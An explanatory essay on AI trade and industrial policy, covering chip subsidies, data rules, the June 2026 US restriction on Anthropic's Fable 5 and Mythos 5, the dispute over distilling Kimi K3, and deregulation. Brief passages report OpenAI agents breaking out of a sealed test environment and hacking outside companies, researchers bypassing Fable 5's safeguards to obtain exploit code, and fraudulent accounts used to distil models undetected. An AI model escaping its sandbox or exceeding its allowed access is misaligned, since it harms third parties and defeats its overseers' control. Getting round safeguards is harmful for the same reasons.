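These sums are hard to compare, since some are grants, some are loans and some are private investment that governments hope to attract. The best count comes from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, which tracked support for 525 large manufacturers from 2005 to 2024. Relative to their revenue, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much as firms in OECD countries. Subsidies to Chinese chipmakers reached nearly 10 per cent of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run world average of just over 2 per cent. The OECD links subsidies to 60 per cent of the market share gained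 by growing Chinese firms, compared with 22 per cent for growing firms worldwide. It found no significant gains in productivity.

Beijing rejected the report as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. In Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Chinese economists object that 147 Chinese firms are a small sample. That is a fair point about the smaller private companies that lead much of Chinese AI. But the OECD leaves out support through state shareholdings, so it misses much of what the Big Fund does. China's direct subsidies may have peaked. RAND finds that they have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened and Beijing relied more on mandates.

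### When a subsidy moves a factory and when it adds one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip factory costs $10 billion to build and run, and that a government values having it in its own country at $1.5 billion because of the jobs and secure supply.

If the factory will earn $12 billion, the company will build it somewhere without a subsidy. Two governments that both want it can still outbid each other until one offers $1.5 billion, which is all the factory is worth to that government, so neither government gains. The money goes to the company's shareholders, and the world gets no extra chips.

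If the factory would earn only $8 billion, the company will not build it without $2 billion of aid. Suppose one government provides it. The extra chips lower prices and save buyers $4 billion, $3 billion of it abroad. Existing chipmakers, all of them foreign, lose $2.5 billion. The host country and the rest of the world each gain $0.5 billion.

If a second government pays for an identical factory, prices fall again, and each new factory earns only $5 billion and needs $5 billion of aid.

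| Change in $ billion, compared with no subsidies | Bidding for one factory | One extra factory | Two extra factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | −1.5 | −2 | −10 |
| Shareholders of the subsidised company | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip buyers | 0 | +4 | +11 |
| Existing chipmakers | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Value of hosting | 0 | +1.5 | +3 |
| **World** | **0** | **+1** | **−1** |

(The table assumes that demand rises in a straight line as prices fall, and that existing chipmakers keep producing as much as before.)

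Only the bidding war clearly fails Rodrik's test, because the winner gains the factory that the loser would have had. The extra factories hurt foreign chipmakers, but the host's gain doesn't depend on that harm. Two extra factories are wasteful, mainly for the taxpayers who fund them.

Advanced chips in 2026 look most like the case in the middle column. AI developers buy nearly everything chipmakers can produce, so another factory would probably add to world supply. Solar panels, which governments have subsidised even more heavily, look more like the case in the last column. Governments are deciding now on subsidies for chip factories that take years to build, so chips could also end up in the last column if the AI boom slows.

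Subsidies can also fail to produce a factory. Germany pledged nearly €10 billion towards a €30 billion Intel plant in Magdeburg, which Intel cancelled in July 2025. Intel has also delayed its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 or later, despite American grants. Martín Espejo concludes that money attracts announcements more easily than it creates suppliers, trained workers and customers. CSIS's comparison of chip spending from 2014 to 2023 supports this conclusion. In Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*, a CSIS researcher calls China's effort a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge.

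The best defence of chip subsidies is that they can make supply more resilient. Bown and Wang (2024) stress the risk of concentrating production in a few places in East Asia, where a disaster or a political dispute could interrupt it. A subsidy that only moves a factory from Taiwan to Arizona or Hokkaido therefore has some value, even for a carmaker in Brazil, which is safer if an earthquake in one country can't stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. The argument is weaker for a tenth location than for a second, and governments don't coordinate where new factories go.

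### Computing time for local users

Some governments subsidise the use of chips instead of their production. By March 2024, about seventeen Chinese cities had promised computing vouchers, which AI start-ups use to rent time in data centres. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan and pays up to 30 per cent of the rent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Aaronson attributes the rising costs that led to the vouchers directly to chip controls by the United States and its allies.

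The EU's AI factories are free for approved users and less closed than Aaronson suggests. Applicants from Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and Ukraine can use part of the time on the older machines run by EuroHPC JU, the body in charge of Europe's shared supercomputers, according to its *FAQs AI Factories*, but firms in Brazil, India or Kenya can't. The much larger gigafactories will serve users resident in participating states. EuroHPC JU plans to select up to seven in early 2027 and expects more than €20 billion of private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The United States runs a smaller pilot for researchers based in the country, apparently including foreigners at American universities.

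Foreign start-ups may be hurt as chip buyers as well as competitors, because a gigafactory's large order can make chips more expensive or slower to arrive while supply is short. This effect should fade as chipmakers expand production, which public orders encourage them to do.

### Rules on where data may go

Data localisation rules require firms to store data on servers inside the country. According to Aaronson, the US Trade Representative listed seven countries in 2024 whose localisation rules distort trade, including China, Russia, South Korea and Vietnam. Other laws let data leave under conditions. The EU's privacy law allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protections the EU considers adequate, and by 2024 it had approved only fifteen. Firms elsewhere can still receive European data, but they need special contracts drafted by lawyers. India allows transfers by default,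 except to countries it has put on a restricted list. China reviews exports of "important data". Foreign firms told reporters that they still did not understand the term after Beijing revised the rules in 2024.

These laws protect people from misuse of their records, a benefit that doesn't depend on harming foreign companies. But some officials also want the laws to help local firms. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, said in 2020 that European data would be used "for European companies in priority". Japan, by contrast, has opened its data-sharing schemes to foreign companies.

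Data localisation rules can strengthen the large foreign companies they were meant to restrain. Local servers are expensive, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the cost over far more customers than a small domestic cloud company can.

The American rule on bulk personal data, by contrast, names the countries it targets. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has barred data brokers from selling large sets of Americans' sensitive data to buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran and three other states. It also requires safeguards when firms with such ties would gain access to the data by supplying services, staff or investment. A data set counts as large if it covers more than 100 people's genomes, 10,000 people's health or financial data, or 100,000 people's ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers.

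The rule makes little sense as commercial policy, because Chinese companies lose a source of data and American brokers lose customers, but American AI developers gain no data. Its thresholds fit a security purpose better, since they are strictest for the data that a spy agency could use to identify or blackmail someone.

### Europe's cloud bill

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed rules on who may store sensitive public data. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) reports that three American companies hold more than 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market. The American CLOUD Act can force these companies to hand over data stored abroad, and American sanctions can force them to drop a customer. In 2025, officials of the International Criminal Court lost access to Visa, Mastercard and Amazon after Washington sanctioned them.

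The bill has four levels, and public bodies choose one according to how sensitive the data is.

| Level | What the cloud provider must show | Estimated share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity keeps the data on servers in the EU, and no foreign law makes the provider report unexploited software flaws | About 70% |
| 2 | Also, no foreign government can reach the data or cut off the service | About 20% |
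| 3 | Also, no foreign country or company controls the provider | Under 10% |
| 4 | Also, its components are free of foreign control | About 1% |

Accounts differ on how much of the market this closes to American companies. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* treats the lower two levels as open to them. Propp thinks level 2 would be hard for them to reach, because the CLOUD Act also applies to their European servers. If he is right, the bill affects nearly a third of contracts instead of about a tenth, although public bodies could still use an American provider where no adequate alternative exists.

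The bill has a commercial aim as well as a security one. OVHcloud, a French provider, has estimated that it needs 15 per cent of public contracts closed to foreign companies to become large enough to compete. Several European governments also claim the power to demand data held abroad. Still, a hospital that fears losing access to its servers in a diplomatic dispute gains from having a second supplier, whether or not Microsoft loses money. Governments in Asia and Latin America that depend on American or Chinese clouds have the same reason to want a second supplier.

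### American money in Chinese AI

The Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology took effect in January 2025. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company whose AI is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that leading American models passed in 2023. They must report investments in companies whose AI was trained with more than 10²³ operations. They may still buy shares on a stock exchange, so the rule mainly affects investment in start-ups. Congress strengthened the legal basis for the restrictions in December 2025.

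Chinese start-ups lose funding and the expertise that comes with it, and American investors lose any returns they would have earned. The American economy gains little directly, though some of the money may go to domestic start-ups. As with the rules on bulk data, the main benefit is a weaker rival, which only the security argument can justify. That argument closely fits the ban on investing in military and surveillance systems, but it is a weaker fit for the training threshold, which also covers companies that make large models for translators or shoppers.

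### Competition for researchers

Chinese provinces offer incentives to attract AI specialists, and in October 2025 Beijing introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require a job offer. By contrast, in September 2025 US President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the visa that technology companies use most to hire skilled foreigners.

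A researcher can't work full-time in two countries, so when one country recruits a researcher, another loses one, and the loser is often the country that paid for the training. But the recruiting country gains from the research, not from the other country's loss. That loss is smaller if emigrants publish their work, return later or send business home.

Exit restrictions are harsher. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. This keeps skills at home and denies them to a rival. Researchers suffer most, because they lose jobs, conferences and colleagues abroad. The restrictions also reduce the informal contact through which scientists in rival countries learn what worries the other side.

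### What world trade law allows

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and its basic rule is non-discrimination. A member must treat goods from all other members alike, and must not tax or regulate imports more harshly than domestic products. But it may subsidise domestic producers alone.

World Trade Organization rules ban subsidies outright if they depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. Cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips appears to break the rule on domestic goods. American, Japanese and European aid for chip factories is generally legal unless it harms another member's industry. The injured country can then bring a case or put an extra duty on the subsidised imports.

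These subsidy rules cover goods but not services, which leaves a large gap for AI. A computing voucher for a company that sells chatbot subscriptions mostly falls outside them. Members promised equal treatment for foreign firms in some service industries, but the EU and others kept the right to limit subsidies to their own firms. The services agreement also lets members restrict data to protect privacy, provided the restriction is not disguised protectionism. Investment bans and visas lie largely outside WTO law. Public purchasing, which matters for the European cloud bill, comes under a separate agreement that China has not joined.

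The widest exception is for security. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as trade in military supplies, war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each country judges for itself when the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it. On that reading, a ban on selling chips to an army is much easier to defend than a subsidy for a shopping chatbot.

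Governments rarely have to test such arguments, because a losing party can block the ruling. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and refused to approve new judges, so since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The United States did this after panels rejected the security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022. When China complained about American chip controls that December, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

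WTO members must report their subsidies, but the OECD found that 70 per cent reported nothing in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 1995. In *Technological progress and the new industrial policy*, Alayande and Turobov (2024) connect the WTO's troubles with a wider turn towards deals between two or three countries. Such deals are quicker to reach, but they give little protection to countries that others don't need as partners.

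### Countries that cannot match the spending

Japan budgeted roughly $8 billion for AI and chips in fiscal 2026, more than the national budget of many African states. Some developing countries do subsidise industry, and the OECD found that manufacturers in Brazil, India and Indonesia received about as much in subsidies, relative to their revenue, as North American manufacturers. But the governments of these three countries have far less to spend on a single chip factory.

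The poorest countries may lose less from chip subsidies than it seems. They buy chips but make none, so if subsidies raise world supply, these countries benefit from lower prices without losing an industry. Countries that hope to enter the industry, such as India, are more exposed because they have to compete with factories that richer governments helped build.

Restrictions on data and computing bring poor countries no such benefit. Aaronson cites the World Bank's finding that lower-income countries lack the infrastructure and skills to profit from their own data, so they have to import the services that others build with it. Singapore's deputy privacy commissioner, Denise Wong, warned that the many complex rules on data transfers make it harder to share data for AI. Start-ups in small markets need foreign data most and can least afford to comply with a different law in every country. Nobody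 seems to have measured the total cost to such countries. Trade law offers these countries little help, because it is hard to prove harm to an industry that never got started.

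## Restricting and copying frontier models

Countries that can't afford chip factories can still use frontier models, because American developers sell access over the internet. The models run in the developers' data centres, and customers never receive the weights. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had tried to control exports of those weights. In June 2026 the Trump administration went further and restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models.

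### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking.

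Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

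| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

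The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *The Once and Future Fable*, a post on LessWrong, also questions Anthropic's comparison. A weaker model may recognise a flaw in a preselected snippet of code but be unable to search a whole codebase on its own with few false alarms, as Mythos can. Anthropic's tests show that this demonstration revealed little, but they are weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have allowed.

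Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models. The Commerce Department can restrict access again at its discretion.

### Whether using a model is an export

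Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department fairly regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

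Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One restricts exports for military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it does little to explain a ban that applies to Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as receiving an export.

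American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The standard example is handing over source code. But a Fable user sees only answers, and the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Officials could reply that a customer who asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't count showing a foreigner the program as a release.

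A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what evidence the department had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

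The order seemed inconsistent with the administration's own policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to thirty days' access before a release. It expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Yet on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

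### How allies reacted

European governments were already frustrated that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, who called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. He expects the ban to have a similar effect. He also counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 national AI projects, but many of these probably began before June, so they are poor evidence of the ban's effect.

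Allies complained but did not break with Washington. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, while the ban was still in force. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the European Commission kept using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, while it sought access to Mythos. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that partners help shape such controls rather than have them imposed on them.

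American exporters also had reason to complain. The White House runs a programme to sell American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that the ban showed officials no longer cared about its strategy (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems on an American model now has to plan for losing access to that model overnight.

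### The trusted partner proposal

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, when the ban was only days old. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from it (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Lutnick himself pitched privileged access for such partners, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

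A partner could search its own banks, power grids and hospitals for flaws before an attacker did. France saw a danger in denying allies such tools, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. But partners would not control a model that runs on American servers, and Washington could still withdraw the exemption. CEPA warns that access would become a privilege. Countries outside the group would get nothing from the scheme, although German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

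The G7 leaders did not adopt the scheme in any of their nine declarations. In the declaration on growth, they asked finance ministers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and cyber experts to share information about frontier models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, the French president (Macron, 2026) announced a looser plan for a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finish the work in September. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used "trusted partners" to mean a list of American organisations.

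### How distillation works

Washington also wants to stop foreign developers from copying the abilities of American models. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of prompts to one model, called the teacher, records its answers, and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, and it gives the student some of the same abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

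Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch*, published by ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, notes that distillation is not illegal and that American firms use it too. But distilling another company's model without permission breaks that company's terms of service.

Distillation is hard to detect. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, and it risks blocking honest customers.

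On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to coordinate their defences, and both houses of Congress took up bills against the practice, according to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai. In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation attack on its models so far. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Anthropic's coding assistant.

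### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. The company ranked it behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in overall capability (Quartz, 2026). On 22 July Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). Researchers objected that they had seen no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

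The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot could have used it for only about eighteen days before releasing K3. That may be long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but a model as large as K3 would have acquired most of its knowledge earlier. Moonshot could have distilled older American models for much longer, and Kratsios's description of the platform would also cover that.

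On 23 July British and American government testers reported that K3 performed well below other frontier models on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The result is weak evidence about whether Moonshot copied Fable, because Fable's classifiers block most requests related to hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. But it suggests that any copying did not transfer the ability that worried Washington in June, which makes the dispute look more commercial than military.

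China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials and state media see the accusation as part of a campaign to contain China's open-weight AI. The American chip controls make that suspicion understandable, but they don't show that Moonshot is innocent.

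The United States first responded with threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies. Officials had also considered adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List. Axios expects that this would effectively cut off American users who had no licence. Earlier that summer, however, the administration had held back a blacklist of more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. November's rule on rented chips was the measure most likely to hurt Moonshot, but it does nothing to stop distillation.

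### Open weights as foreign policy

Chinese companies had practical reasons to release open models. They were short of the best chips, so they concentrated on models built with "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW. A free model also attracts users who would not otherwise try an unfamiliar supplier. Beijing has since made open release part of its diplomacy. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that, while the G7 was discussing trusted partners, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a planned AI cooperation organisation.

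In July Chinese officials and executives made the same pitch in Geneva to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries, according to Semafor. A week later Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The US State Department replied that such offers lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards.

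Many of the intended users are cautious about both powers. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, but the country is developing its own model, which lets start-ups use either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Officials elsewhere worry that Chinese developers don't disclose their training data and that the models repeat Beijing's views on subjects such as Taiwan. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem less concerned.

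The June ban helped the Chinese pitch, but Chinese models were already popular. In early June, they held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Sureka's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Sureka also puts the price of one DeepSeek model at about a sixtieth of Anthropic's. Price alone could explain much of the demand for Chinese models.

According to ICAS, Chinese regulators were thought to be considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones, to protect security and China's competitive position. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with Xi's speech. The regulators had not ended open release by late 2026, when the best open-weight models were still Chinese. Any future limit would have to apply before a model is published, because no government can recall copies that people have already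 downloaded.

### Who is safer when a model is restricted

The safety case for limiting access to a model like Mythos is strong. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start.

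But that is an argument for vetting users, and nationality is a poor substitute for vetting. An American criminal is more dangerous than a German hospital, yet the June order treated only the hospital as a risk. The order also took Mythos away from the American defenders who were already using it.

Countries without access still get some protection. If an American company finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, a clinic in Kenya can install the patch too. But foreign defenders are unlikely to check software that a Kenyan power company wrote for itself. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers organisations that are slow to install it.

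The head start from restricting a model may also be short. According to CEPA, many Chinese AI systems have fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and will probably match its capabilities within months. American export controls don't cover them. If they catch up that soon, countries that can't use those months to repair their computer systems will face the same attacks with less preparation. Restricting the most dangerous models is easier to justify if foreign hospitals, banks and utilities can apply for access on published terms.

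Restriction can also feed the security dilemma. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology announced its own alternative to Mythos and presented the American model as a strategic capability that China needed to have too. Other governments may draw the same conclusion, and each new model of this kind gives attackers another one to steal.

### Whether open release harms the neighbours

The June ban does not fit Rodrik's definition of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. It cost Anthropic sales and shut out American users as well as foreign ones, so the American economy gained nothing obvious from the harm abroad. A trusted partner scheme could come closer to the definition if Washington gave access only to governments that weakened their technology laws, because its gain would then depend on how badly other governments needed the model. The European Commission evidently anticipated such a demand,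 since its spokesman said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

Distillation may well be unfair, but it also passes the test, because Moonshot would gain from what its model learned even if Anthropic lost no customers. Widespread copying makes a lead less valuable, which weakens the incentive to race, but it also gives the leading developers a reason to close their models to foreigners.

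Releasing models openly benefits most of the people who use them, and Chinese companies would gain users even if American developers lost no sales. Buyers also depend less on the developer than they would with a closed model, because they can keep running their version even if the developer stops supporting it.

Misuse is the harder problem. Anthropic could respond to Amazon's report by adding a classifier and blocking the technique for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that to copies on other people's computers, and users can remove its safeguards. The victims of an attack may live in countries that never used the model. Under Rodrik's definition, this harm is still a side effect, like pollution, because the developer does not profit from the attacks. Aaronson's looser definition could cover it, since the developer gains users while others bear part of the risk.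 Chinese banks and hospitals are also at risk, which gives Beijing its own reason to consider limits.

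## Weaker rules at home for the sake of competition

A government could require every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, whether the weights are open or closed. Engineers would have to spend time on tests and reports, and a release might have to wait for the results. If leaders believe that a rival country's developers don't have this burden, they may fear losing companies to that country or falling behind it, and drop the rule. The rival's officials can then cite the repeal as a reason to drop their own rule.

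The fear of losing companies is easy to exaggerate. A company can escape a rule by moving abroad only if the rule depends on where the company is based, and the EU's AI Act covers anyone who sells AI in the EU. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Delay is a more serious worry, at least when a rule holds up training and not just sales in one market.

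Under Rodrik's test, a government that relaxes a rule to lure companies from neighbouring countries is pursuing a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, because it gains only what those countries lose. Relaxing the rule to save domestic developers money doesn't meet the test, because the government would gain even if no foreign company lost anything.

### Whether dropping rules buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that developing AI faster, even by a month, protects a country better than safety oversight could "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, a state should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that countries are competing. He argues that giving up rules would make a country safer only if the resulting lead lasted, if rules slowed developers down, and if being first protected the country more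 than haste endangered it, and he doubts all three conditions.

Abiri's evidence that leads are short comes mostly from tests of models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri argues that this happens because knowledge spreads through open models and researchers who change jobs, and because costs fall quickly. The price of running a model of a given ability dropped 280-fold in about two years.

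Some of these figures overstate the convergence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but scores on any exam bunch together once the best models answer most questions correctly. His broader finding has held up better, since the best Chinese open-weight models were still only some months behind at the end of 2026. Anthropic is more optimistic about American prospects. In one of its scenarios for 2028, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened controls on chips and distillation in time.

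A short lead also makes winning less valuable, which favours restraint, as in the two-state game. But a short lead is easier to lose, and a rule that causes a three-month delay could erase it. A government that wants to be ahead for its own sake would therefore find such a rule harder to accept.

Abiri also argues that good rules need not slow developers much. Companies report that clear procedures streamline their work, and he points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. A research review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is a good answer to the claim that requiring developers to publish safety tests would let China win the race, but it does not justify a compulsory waiting period, which works only if it slows developers down.

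His argument about safety is the strongest of the three. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that their developers cannot control. A country's own models can cause all of these harms, so defeating a rival would not prevent them. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and China was not involved. But American rules would not stop an attacker from using a Chinese model, so a country that regulates alone removes only part of the danger.

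Much less evidence supports the last step of the spiral, in which the rival responds by weakening its own rules. Abiri's main Chinese example is the generative AI measures that Beijing issued in July 2023. The final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing of services and an unrealistic demand that their output be accurate, but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict control of content. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial because its deliberations are closed. Beijing also could not have been responding to American deregulation, because Washington had no general AI rules to repeal at the time. It may have been trying to catch up, which fits the fear of falling behind but not the spiral.

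### Washington's repeal and the fight with the states

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Abiri, he dismissed its requirements as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, and promised in a replacement order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

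Officials cited competition as a reason for repealing Biden's AI order, but party politics explains the repeal at least as well. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing left-wing ideas on AI. A Republican president would probably have revoked it even if China had no AI industry. The repeal also saved developers little time, since the order's reporting requirement applied to only a handful of companies and did not let the government stop a release.

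The fight over state laws has more to do with cost. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Nearly all of those senators also wanted to beat China, so appealing to that goal was not enough to win their votes. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

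Companies had a domestic reason to support such efforts, because complying with fifty sets of state rules is expensive whether their competitors are foreign or American. OpenAI told the government that state laws could hurt economic competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws affecting frontier models. Anthropic opposed the moratorium as "too blunt an instrument", but wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that it would prefer a single national standard for transparency.

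The argument that restricting American technology companies would help China also predates the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Whether or not such arguments are true, they are convenient for any large American company facing new rules.

### Delay in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its requirements set to apply in stages. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission's spokesman ruled it out. Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It proposed that the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices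 apply as late as August 2028.

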